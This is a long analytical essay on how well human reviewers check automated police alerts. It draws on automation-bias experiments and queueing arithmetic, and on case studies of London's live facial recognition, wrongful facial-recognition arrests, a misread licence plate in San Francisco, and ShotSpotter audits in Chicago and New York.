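The reviewers' load is the number of seconds of work that arrive each hour divided by the number of seconds they have to do it. If two reviewers each take 45 seconds per alert and 120 alerts arrive each hour, the load is 5,400 ÷ 7,200, or 0.75. At 200 alerts an hour, the load is 1.25, and the reviewers have only 36 seconds for each alert even if they never take a break.

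Reviewers can fall behind even with a load below 1, because alerts come in bunches. If alerts arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, the standard formula for a queue with two servers gives an average wait of 58 seconds at 120 alerts an hour. At 150 an hour, the load is still only 0.94, but the average wait is almost five and a half minutes.

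When alerts arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, a department has four choices. The first is to let the alerts queue. If 200 arrive each hour and reviewers finish 160, the backlog will reach 160 after four hours, and a new alert will then wait an hour. That delay may be acceptable for an old burglary, but an hour-old alert is useless for stopping a moving car.

The reviewers can also skim, which here means saving at least nine seconds per alert. They might stop checking whether the list of stolen cars is up to date, and a log that records only which button they pressed would not show this. Researchers can measure skimming more directly. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), participants had to uncover hidden X-ray images of luggage with a mouse, which recorded how much of each image they had seen before deciding.

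Filtering means raising the score at which the software sends an alert. To bring the load back to 0.75, the department would have to remove 80 of the 200 alerts. If five of those 80 were genuine, the reviewers would never see them. The software would have made the final decision in those cases, even though a person still approved every alert that appeared.

The last choice is to hire more reviewers. A third reviewer brings the load down to 0.83 and a fourth to 0.63. Of the four choices, only hiring preserves both the 45 seconds and the number of alerts. It is also expensive, and a department may have to add staff to use software it bought to save staff time.

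### Faces shown for two, five or ten seconds

The formula leaves out how well people check an alert in the time they have. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested this with 129 people recruited online in the United States. Each person saw 78 pairs of faces, each for two, five or ten seconds. After each pair, participants decided on their own whether the photographs showed the same person. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and gave a final answer.

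The system's answers came from a real algorithm that had judged all 78 pairs correctly. The researchers reversed six answers that had been close to the borderline, two at each viewing time, and truthfully told participants that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

At all three viewing times, the system's advice made people more accurate overall but less accurate when the system was wrong. The overall improvement was largest at two seconds. On average, people with the advice were less accurate than the system alone, so they must have overruled its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones.

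People made more mistakes on their own after a short look, so a good system had more to correct. The larger gain at two seconds therefore does not by itself show that they became less careful. The faces had also disappeared by the time the advice arrived. A police operator can usually look at the photographs again, which might help them catch errors that Hua's participants could not.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers produced a similar pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant. People had scored well without help, so the researchers suspected that the test was too easy and switched to harder faces. This explanation is reasonable, and they preregistered both experiments, but it means the effect of time pressure may be small when the images are easy to compare.

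### Whether the machine's advice comes first

People may rely on a machine less if they make up their own minds before they see its answer. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), using logic puzzles in which participants acted as doctors and chose medicines for sick aliens. Some participants saw a recommendation and an explanation before they answered, and some saw them only after giving a first answer. Others had no help, or a random mix of all three.

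In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers on the screen or without time pressure. Those under time pressure over-relied on the machine more when its advice came first than in the other arrangements, and they also answered faster. People without time pressure did not show this difference. The researchers see the advice as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust as they think, and they suggest that people in a hurry stop adjusting sooner.

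In an earlier experiment with 159 people, a timer appeared and disappeared between five-minute blocks. People changed how they worked when they first saw it, but changed little when it went away. If police operators react similarly, a busy hour could affect how they check alerts in the quiet hour that follows. A 20-minute experiment is only weak evidence for this, but it is a reason to be careful about judging reviewers by their average workload.

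Rieger and Manzey found a similar benefit from giving advice after people had made their own assessment. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* describes two experiments in which people inspected X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, either alone or with an aid of higher or lower reliability. Time pressure made people's decisions worse, and the aid reduced this harm only when its advice came second.

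Hua's participants also answered before they saw the advice, yet the system's errors still misled them. Answering first helps, but it does not make people reliable at catching mistakes. It can also take time. Suppose forming an independent judgement adds 15 seconds to each of the 45-second reviews above. At 120 alerts an hour, the two reviewers' load rises from 0.75 to 1, which leaves them no spare time. A department that wants this protection needs more reviewers or fewer alerts.

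Time pressure does not always increase reliance. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and others in which reliance rose or fell depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

### When following the machine is the better choice

The engineer Mary Cummings warned in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people may ignore or never look for contrary evidence once a computer has given them an answer, and that short deadlines can make this worse. An experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, including Cummings, later tested part of this idea. Participants matched missiles to missions and had less time towards the end. They used the automation significantly more often under pressure, but their strategies did not change significantly. Their greater use of the automation therefore does not show that they accepted whatever it suggested.

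Accepting an algorithm's suggestion can be sensible when time is short. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people worked with a highly reliable aid. With plenty of time, they tended to ignore its advice and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did as well as the aid or better. Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit in either of their experiments, so police should not expect hurrying people to improve their decisions.

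A higher accuracy score would not prove that anyone was reviewing the machine's work. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions about faces and gets 950 right. An operator who accepts all of them is right 95% of the time but catches none of the 50 errors. A second operator, who catches 30 of the errors but also rejects 60 correct decisions, is right only 92% of the time.

A manager who looks only at accuracy would prefer the first operator, although a computer could accept every answer without her. The second operator protects 30 people from a false match but wrongly rejects 60 correct matches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences. The second operator is probably doing more good if a rejected match only means that an officer asks for another photograph, but this is less clear if it means letting a violent suspect leave.

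### Missed events and wrong prompts

Automation bias also occurs without a tight deadline. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes the experiment in more detail. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that told them when to respond to an event.

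The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aid also gave six prompts that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65%.

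For police, the events that software fails to flag may matter more than its wrong alerts. An operator who receives alerts might watch the cameras less closely and miss an event that the software also missed. Reviewing every alert would not catch such events.

Students with the aid performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The bias is a reason to be careful about how people use an aid, but it doesn't show that they would do better without one.

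Trained pilots made similar mistakes. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in one simulated flight shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of a fire were available. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough evidence of a fire.

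Skitka then tested whether a second person would help by assigning 144 students to work alone or in pairs, with 48 crews of each kind. The pairs did not do significantly better. Neither telling students that they must verify each prompt nor displaying the word "Verify" beside it helped significantly. Training them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce the number of events they missed.

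This result limits what a department can gain by hiring. Each person has more time per alert if a new reviewer takes half of them, but if both reviewers check every alert together, each still has as many to check as before and may rely on the other. However, Skitka also had the second student in each pair do arithmetic problems, so her experiment does not rule out a benefit when both people can concentrate on the check.

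### Where the 75% error figure comes from

In *Tightening the OODA Loop*, Vagle writes that studies have "repeatedly shown" that automation bias leads users to wrong decisions at rates of up to 75%, even when they have the information they need. He cites only one source for this, a 2000 article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick on accountability and automation bias. The 75% figure does not match the 65% and 41% from their 1999 experiment.

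Vagle cites the second page of the article, where authors usually discuss earlier research instead of their own results. Aviation Today describes an earlier study that fits, in which 75% of crews with equipment that automatically sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists. This is probably the simulated engine shutdown experiment that Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) report in *Electronic Checklists*.

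If that is the source, Vagle's 75% comes from one decision in one simulated emergency. In the same simulation, 25% of pilots using paper checklists made the same choice, and that figure should be reported too. The difference of 50 percentage points is still large and supports his concern. But the 75% is not a general error rate for people who use computers, and it should not be applied to police officers. Students in Skitka's experiment made errors often enough to justify Vagle's warning without that figure.

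### Advice that officials already agree with

Vagle also expected hierarchy to make officers more likely to obey machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares US military cadets with the general public and considers both automation bias and the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a machine too soon. It describes the evidence on how armed forces actually interact with AI as limited, but there is a more direct test for police.

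In *"Just like I thought"* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They varied whether the recommendation agreed with the officer's professional judgement and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the advice more when it matched what they already thought. The explanations had no detectable effect on their trust.

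This is good evidence that police officers do not blindly obey software. An officer who knows that a street is quiet may reject a recommendation to patrol it. But her experience, part of what Boyd called orientation, also affects which advice she questions, so she is a poor check on errors she shares. If old arrest records and her own experience both suggest that a district has the most crime, the software's forecast will seem to confirm her view, even though the records and her experience may both come from years of extra patrols there.

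In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied a more troubling version of this habit, what they call selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. In their first experiment, 605 people in the Netherlands were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert.

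The second experiment, with 904 people, again found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from an expert. But they were more likely to follow advice from either source when it fitted a stereotype. A human reviewer could therefore make a system less fair, even if its errors fell equally on two groups, by correcting more of the errors that harmed one group than the other.

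Selective adherence did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and civil servants may simply differ from the public. Selective adherence is a risk to look for in police work, but these results do not establish that police officers show it.

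Neither study tested time pressure, so their results don't show whether a hurried officer would follow the software more often or fall back on her own first impression. These responses could have very different effects when her impression differs from the software's output.

### Does speed remove review, weaken it or make room for it?

Some people say that faster systems remove human review, others say that they weaken it, and supporters often say that automation frees time for it. To test these claims, researchers would need to measure what share of the machine's errors reviewers catch at different speeds. They would also need to count how many correct answers reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

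ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper about autonomous weapons, makes the strongest claim, that oversight by a human on the loop "collapses under realistic operational conditions". It attributes this to automation bias and short decision times, among other causes. Oversight certainly fails in a system that allows 20 seconds for a veto when the check takes 25. It also fails for some alerts whenever the load stays above 1 and the system acts on any alert that nobody has reviewed in time. In the example with 200 alerts an hour and two reviewers, 40 alerts an hour, or one in five, would eventually go ahead unchecked.

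In the experiments, some review continued when people had time to look. Skitka's students rejected about a third of the wrong prompts on average, but they varied widely. Almost a quarter followed all six wrong prompts, and only one student followed none. Swaroop and colleagues also found that they could use people's behavior in the first half of a session to predict who would rely too much on the machine in the second. Some operators may therefore stop reviewing while others on the same shift continue to review well.

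The claim that speed weakens review has better support. Speed weakens review if people with less time catch fewer errors or look at less evidence, even though they can still change the outcome. Swaroop's main experiment and the luggage experiments suggest that this happens. So does an experiment with medical X-rays that Hua and colleagues cite, in which people with an automated aid searched the images less when they had less time.

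These experiments tested decisions that take seconds, mostly with volunteers who had no police training. They don't show that cutting a supervisor's review from ten minutes to nine does as much harm as cutting a comparison of two faces from ten seconds to two. The harm probably depends on whether the reviewer has to skip a useful check. In the stolen car example, losing the ten seconds a dispatcher needs to check whether the list is up to date could matter more than losing several minutes of rereading the same report.

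Automation can free time for review if it takes over part of the reviewer's work and the department lets him keep the time saved. Suppose he spends 20 of his 45 seconds looking up a vehicle's registration, and software can do this instantly. He could use those 20 seconds to check whether the photograph shows the right car, or the department could expect each review to take 25 seconds and raise the number of alerts from 120 to 216 an hour. The load for two reviewers would be 0.75 either way, but only the first arrangement gives them more time to think about each case.

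There is little evidence that people gain this time. In Skitka's first experiment, students with and without the aid reported the same difficulty and effort. Those with the aid were also no better at following the target with the joystick, which suggests that the aid had not freed much of their attention. But Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Rastogi and others in which more time made people less attached to a machine's suggestion and more likely to use their own knowledge.

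More time does not always enable reviewers to catch a machine's mistakes. In a study by Levy and others, people labelling medical records spent longer on cases where the machine's suggestion was wrong, but were still less accurate on them than on cases where it was right. An extra minute helps a dispatcher who can call the owner of a supposedly stolen car much more than one who can only look at the same match and score again.

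## Review of facial recognition and number-plate matches

When a street camera matches a face in a crowd, officers have seconds to check the match before the person walks out of reach. A detective who searches a database for a face from old security footage can take days to review the result. The best-known wrongful arrests come from these slower searches, which suggests that lack of time is not the main reason human review fails.

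### From watchlist to stop

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with photographs of people the police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police have used it since 2016. The High Court's judgment on the force's policy, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), explains how the technology works.

Before a deployment, officers compile a watchlist, and the software turns each photograph on it into a biometric template, a set of numbers that describes the face. The cameras film a small area where they can get clear pictures. The software makes a template of each face there, compares it with those on the list and calculates a similarity score. A score above a preset threshold produces an alert. Otherwise, the software immediately deletes the passer-by's template and blurs their face on the operator's screen.

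Specially trained "engagement officers" then compare the two pictures and decide whether the match is good enough to act on. Under the policy, an alert must not automatically lead to a stop and is not by itself sufficient grounds for an arrest, search or detention. Officers should make further enquiries first. If someone won't cooperate, officers may sometimes arrest the person before checking, but must then check as soon as they reasonably can.

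| Step | Who can prevent a mistake | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | The officers who compile it and the one who authorises the deployment | Any time before the deployment |
| Threshold | The force, which chooses the number | Any time before the deployment |
| Camera and similarity score | Nobody, as the software works alone | None |
| Alert | The officers who compare the pictures | Usually seconds |
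| Stop | The officer who speaks to the person | Minutes |
| Arrest | The officer, after further enquiries | As long as the enquiries take |

How long officers have to check an alert depends largely on how far beyond the camera they stand. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second reaches an officer 14 metres beyond the camera in 10 seconds, and an officer 42 metres beyond it in 30 seconds. Officers who stand further away have more time to compare the pictures but are more likely to lose the person in the crowd.

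### Rare errors, but mostly wrong alerts

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, a British research institute, tested the force's software on footage from real deployments. According to the High Court, at a threshold of 0.6 the software wrongly matched about one in 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000.

Suppose 60,000 people pass the cameras while the police are using the longer list. The software will raise about ten false alerts. If five of the passers-by are on the list and the software recognises four of them, officers receive 14 alerts, and ten of those (71%) are wrong. If 100 listed people pass and the software recognises 80, the ten false alerts are 11% of the 90 that officers receive.

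More generally, let *n* be the number of listed people who pass, *d* the share of them that the software recognises, *N* the number of other people who pass, and *f* the false-alert rate. The share of alerts that are right is:

*nd* ÷ (*nd* + *Nf*)

The example assumes that *d* is 80%, which is not a figure from the laboratory's test.

Shortening the watchlist may not make alerts more reliable. Cutting it to 1,000 names would reduce false alerts from about ten to one. But if officers removed names at random, correct alerts would also fall to about a tenth, because fewer of the people who pass would still be listed. About 71% of alerts would still be wrong. To lower that share, officers would need to keep the people most likely to pass.

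Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and received one alert, which was wrong.

The Metropolitan Police had a much higher false-alert rate from January to early September 2024, about one per 33,435 faces, but only 2.1% of their alerts were false. These figures imply an alert for about every 700 faces, so the cameras must have been in places where many people on the watchlist passed. An officer there could reasonably expect the next alert to be right, but that expectation makes automation bias more likely.

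### The London trials of 2018 and 2019

The force's early results were much worse. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) describe six trial deployments they observed from June 2018 to February 2019. The threshold was 0.55. Of the 42 alerts they analysed, officers rejected 16 and acted on 26. Officers lost four of the matched people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 (64%) were not the person on the watchlist.

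The officers accepted the first seven alerts in the analysis, six of which proved wrong. They became more willing to reject matches as they gained experience, though their briefings may have slowed this change. Officers heard that an alert was never enough to confirm a match, but one briefing also described the system as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist.

Control-room operators sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still comparing the pictures. This gave the operators longer to think and let the street officers start looking before the person disappeared. But each time, an officer tried to stop the person, even if the operators eventually rejected the match. At one deployment, the operators adopted a policy of intervening whenever they disagreed about a match. Fussey and Murray call this pattern a "presumption to intervene".

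At the last trial, officers on the street had handheld devices that received each alert at the same time as the control room. The force wanted them to provide a second check, but they never rejected a control-room decision to stop someone and often overruled a decision not to. On at least five occasions they made the final decision themselves, which led to two correct arrests and three stops of the wrong person.

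Rejecting more matches would sometimes have been a mistake. At one trial in Soho, an operator was deciding that a man's age didn't fit the photograph when a colleague, who had already left the van, stopped the man, who was wanted. At Romford, street officers correctly stopped someone whose match the control room had rejected. Police don't normally check a person's identity after rejecting a match, so the trial figures can't show how many of the 16 rejections were mistakes.

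Lack of time caused some of the problems. At Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person reached them within seconds. In Soho, the radio and tablets failed, so an operator ran after a man himself and stopped the wrong person. A later review of the pictures found important differences that he had missed.

Alerts were not frequent on average, but they came in bunches. One Romford deployment produced only 16 alerts all day, but three came within four minutes, and the control room was still dealing with one when the next arrived.

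Officers also made mistakes when they were not busy. At Stratford, they received one alert in ten hours and accepted it. They lost the person, found them again on the shopping centre's cameras, and stopped them, but it was the wrong person. The search should have given the officers another chance to compare the pictures, so lack of time is a poor explanation for this mistake.

A higher threshold would have prevented many of these stops. Fussey and Murray give the alert scores from the last four deployments, in which officers stopped nine people who had been wrongly matched and eight who had been correctly matched. None of the nine wrong matches scored above 0.60, so the 0.64 threshold that the force has used since July 2024 would have prevented all nine alerts, along with five of the eight correct ones. This comparison is rough, because scores from different versions of the software may not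 be comparable.

### The Metropolitan Police's recent record

False alerts have since become rare. The High Court records none among the 453 alerts between 11 September and 31 December 2024, and 12 from January to 10 October 2025. The police had no contact with the person in four of those 12 cases. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, more than three million faces passed the cameras in 2025.

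The number of wrong stops seems to have fallen mainly because officers received fewer false alerts. Better checking by officers probably explains little of the improvement. In 2025 they stopped eight of the 12 people whom the software had wrongly matched, so they caught at most a third of the errors. In the trials they caught at most 16 of 30, or 53%, assuming every match they rejected was wrong. These numbers are small, and the comparison is a little unfair to the officers of 2025, because a higher threshold leaves closer lookalikes, which are harder to reject.

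The force says none of the false alerts led to an arrest. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that in the year to September 2025, officers spoke only briefly to the people they stopped by mistake. Deployments in that period led to 962 arrests. By late 2026, total arrests from deployments since 2024 had passed 3,000, according to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*.

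A correct match does not always identify someone the police should arrest. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, points out that most of the people flagged in the force's annual report were not wanted for arrest. A watchlist can include people under court orders, and an officer may want to check that they are complying.

The list can also be out of date. In one of the Romford trials, the software correctly recognised a man whose case the courts had already dealt with. Officers stopped him and took no further action. Checking his record might have prevented the stop, but comparing the two faces more carefully would not have.

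The annual report also raised the question of racial bias. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether chance could explain why eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people depends on what share of passers-by were Black. If false alerts were equally likely for everyone and half of the passers-by were Black, at least eight out of ten would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If 30% were Black, this would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The sample is too small to measure the size of any bias accurately, but a small sample can still be strong evidence that bias exists.

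The National Physical Laboratory found no significant racial differences at a threshold of 0.6, but it tested recorded footage, and a live watchlist can change the result. If a list contains many young Black men, for example, a young Black man has more chances to resemble someone on it. The force would need to publish the make-up of its watchlists and of the crowds to establish whether live use produces racial differences.

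Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has also audited the force. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the regulator gave live use an overall rating of "reasonable" assurance, but found that the force did not refresh officers' training or officially record who had completed it. This matters because the policy relies on trained officers to reject bad matches.

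### One wrong match and the court's ruling

Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people in London, was one of the claimants in the High Court case. On 23 February 2024 the software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest. Officers near London Bridge stopped Thompson and asked him to prove his identity. They threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints, according to the High Court's summary of its ruling in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

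The brothers looked very alike, so even a careful comparison of the pictures might not have helped. The officers ended the stop after looking up the brother on the national police computer. Thompson also showed them a photograph of his passport. Both sources gave the officers evidence that did not come from the software.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the force's policy left officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras. In April 2026 the court rejected the claim, finding that the policy set clear enough limits. The judges considered the September 2024 policy, not the one in force when officers stopped Thompson.

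Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, observes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges did not assess whether facial recognition was a good way to police. The ruling is therefore not evidence of how well officers catch wrong matches.

### Retrospective searches

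In a retrospective search, an investigator starts with a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, and looks for similar faces in a database. The investigator doesn't have to stop the suspect before they disappear into a crowd, and so can wait for a second opinion, look for other footage or find out where a possible suspect was at the time.

The extra time comes with a harder matching problem. The laboratory's false-match rate rose roughly tenfold when the watchlist grew from 1,000 to 10,000. If the rate kept rising in proportion, a database of one million would produce a false match in about 1.7% of searches for people who were not in it. Real databases and software will differ, but a larger collection generally contains more lookalikes. Many search programs also return the closest faces even if the offender is not in the database.

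Police have more time to review matches from retrospective searches than from live cameras, but this does not necessarily bring better oversight. The Information Commissioner's Office made 18 recommendations about the Metropolitan Police's retrospective searches and 11 about its live cameras. All three that it marked "urgent" concerned retrospective searches. Its audits of five forces also found better compliance for live use than for retrospective use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The audits looked at matters such as training, records and how long police kept images, so they do not show which use produced more wrong matches.

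The Metropolitan Police have begun a six-month trial of a newer tool that falls between the two. Officers photograph one person with a phone and compare the picture with custody photographs. According to UKNIP, officers must first try other reasonable ways to identify the person, and a trained officer must consider the match alongside other information. The person is usually present to answer questions, as in a live stop, but the officer doesn't have to catch them in a crowd.

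### Wrongful arrests after slow searches

In October 2018 a man stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. Months later, the Michigan State Police ran a still from the security footage through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detroit police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft. She picked out Williams. Officers arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

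The police had 15 months between the theft and the arrest. They could have asked Williams where he had been, looked for evidence that placed him in the shop, or found a witness who had seen the thief in person. Instead they relied on a line-up, which added very little because it depended on the same poor picture the software had used. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in that picture, and the contractor then chose the photograph that most resembled the same man.

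In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules. Its officers may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face match. If they go straight from a match to a line-up, they need other evidence connecting the person the witness picks with the crime before they can arrest him. The city also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which its police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

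Later cases involved similar omissions. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who has no connection to the Detroit case, on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman. Facial recognition software had suggested him as a possible match, and the woman had then picked out his photograph. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, which police could have checked in a minute.

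In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota, after police there used facial recognition to identify her. She spent more than five months in jail. The case collapsed after her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Investigators could have sought those records before the arrest.

### How much of this was due to speed

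These cases count against the claim that speed is the main cause of failed review. The investigators had weeks or months, and the checks they missed would have taken little of that time. But cases like these become public because review failed, so we can't tell from them how often slow searches go wrong or whether live cameras do better.

A long investigation is not always careful. A detective with 40 open cases may have a file for three months but spend only an hour on it. He is then under time pressure even though the case is moving slowly. To find out how much this matters, researchers would need to record the hours investigators spend on each match, as well as the dates of the search and the arrest.

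A person stopped after a live match can also challenge it on the spot, by showing officers a passport or explaining that they have confused him with his brother. In a retrospective database search, the suspect may not know that anyone has matched his face until officers arrive with a warrant.

In London, some officers had only seconds to compare two faces and sometimes acted before they had finished. Giving them longer would probably have prevented some of the wrong stops. But an investigator who assumes the match is correct can still misidentify someone, even with plenty of time.

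### Green v. San Francisco

The check missing from a number-plate match can be as simple as reading the plate. One night in March 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car misread the plate of Denise Green's Lexus. Computerworld's *License reader lawsuit can be heard, appeals court rules* reports that the photograph was too dark and blurred to read. The officer operating the camera radioed in the software's reading without checking it against the car, and a dispatcher found that the number belonged to a stolen vehicle.

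The dispatcher's check was accurate but did not help, because it was run on the wrong plate number. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco* notes that the stolen vehicle was a grey truck, while Green was driving a burgundy car. Comparing either the plate or the description with Green's car could have revealed the mistake.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim then stopped Green without reading her plate himself. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (9th Cir. 2014), several officers held her at gunpoint, handcuffed her and made her kneel. They detained her for up to 20 minutes and released her after running the correct plate. The ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error* quotes one officer asking, "It's not a seven?" and a colleague replying, "No, three five zero."

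The camera operator and Kim both failed to read the plate. The operator could have expected whoever stopped the car to check it, and Kim could have taken the radio message as a sign that the operator already had. San Francisco had no formal policy requiring the operator to verify the number. Involving several people did not help because each relied on the same misreading.

Green sued the city, its police department and Kim for wrongful detention, false arrest and excessive force. The trial judge granted the defendants summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial. He considered the stop a reasonable mistake made in good faith.

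The appeals court reversed that decision. Both sides accepted that plate readers sometimes make false matches, and the court would not find the failure to check reasonable without a trial. But it also upheld the trial judge's refusal to rule partly in Green's favor before trial, so it did not hold that every unverified stop is unlawful. It sent the case back for a jury to consider whether the officers should have read the plate before drawing their guns.

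## Gunshot and weapon alarms that send officers

An officer can reread a car's number plate before acting, but the sound that triggers a gunshot alarm is over before anyone reviews it. An AI weapon alarm may be triggered by a few video frames of a moving hand. Both alarms can bring armed officers to people who do not know that a machine has detected them.

### From a bang to a patrol

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system owned by the company SoundThinking, uses microphones placed around a neighbourhood. When they pick up a loud bang, software works out where it came from and whether it resembles gunfire. A reviewer at the company then listens to the recording, and if she accepts it as gunfire, the police receive an alert and send a patrol. SoundThinking advertises that the alert arrives within 60 seconds of the shot.

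The software works out where a sound came from by comparing when it reached each microphone. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so if a bang reaches microphone A half a second before microphone B, it came from somewhere about 172 metres closer to A. The places that fit that description form a curve on the map. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the shot came from a point where the two cross. An echo that bounces off a building and travels an extra 70 metres arrives a fifth of a second late, which can move the crossing point a long way.

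The reviewer can replay the sound and compare it with known gunfire, and may recognise a firework or a nail gun. But she cannot see the street, so even if she correctly identifies a gunshot, she does not know who fired, whether anyone is hurt or whether the shooter is still there.

Giving the reviewer more time would delay the response only slightly. If the software takes 10 seconds, the reviewer takes 40, and the patrol takes five minutes to arrive, doubling the reviewer's time would lengthen the whole response by 11%. A second listen may not help much, though, if the recording is ambiguous.

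Officers who respond to an alert have to make the harder judgement. Two critical reports on ShotSpotter in Chicago followed the death of 13-year-old Adam Toledo, whom an officer shot after a gunfire alert had sent police to the area (WBEZ, 2024). That officer could have learned from an accurate alert only that someone had fired a gun nearby.

### What Chicago counted

One of those reports, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, or about 97 a day. The company had confirmed each alert, and the city had sent police to check it. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of the alerts, and 4,556 of those outcomes indicated evidence of a gun-related crime.

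That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The digital rights group EFF (2021) presents the 9% figure as a share of alerts with a recorded outcome, when it is a share of all alerts. EFF also reports that only 1,056 alerts, about 2%, could be linked to an officer's written record of a stop. The other critical report, by the legal advocacy group MacArthur Justice Center, found that 86% of police deployments to alerts produced no report of any crime.

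Deborah Witzburg, then the deputy inspector general, said of her office's findings, "It's not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value." Her office wanted to know what the police gained by responding to alerts, but more than 8,000 alerts had no recorded outcome. According to the Associated Press, the office concluded that if the department did have better evidence for the system, its record-keeping hindered proper analysis.

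The watchdog also found that the alerts had changed how some officers interacted with residents in areas where alerts were more common, according to WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts 'Rarely' Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime*. In Boyd's terms, past alerts had become part of these officers' orientation. An officer who knows that a street has had 30 alerts this year may be quicker to suspect a man walking fast along it, even if nobody ever confirmed a shot there. Each new alert can then add to the street's reputation.

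### New York's 13%

New York's police began using ShotSpotter in 2014. *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024), an audit by the New York City Comptroller, covered eight months in 2022 and 2023 and found that only 13% of alerts identified confirmed shootings. The Independent reports that the monthly figure ranged from 8% to 20%.

The remaining alerts were either unfounded, meaning that officers found no evidence of a shooting, or unconfirmed, meaning that officers could not establish whether one had happened. Audacy's *NYC surveillance tech on shootings gives false alarms 87% of time* counts both as false alarms in its headline but separates them in the text. It reports that officers spent about 20 minutes on each unfounded alert and half an hour on each unconfirmed one.

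In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts, and 13% were confirmed shootings. If one officer attended each of the other alerts, officers spent between 270 and 410 hours on about 818 unconfirmed alerts.

The company nevertheless met its contractual targets. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* explains that these targets focus on avoiding missed gunfire. The company therefore has good reason to alert police to doubtful sounds, because missed shootings count against it under the contract, while false alarms mostly burden officers and residents. A reviewer who sends police to a firework may be doing what the contract rewards.

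### Why finding nothing does not prove a false alarm

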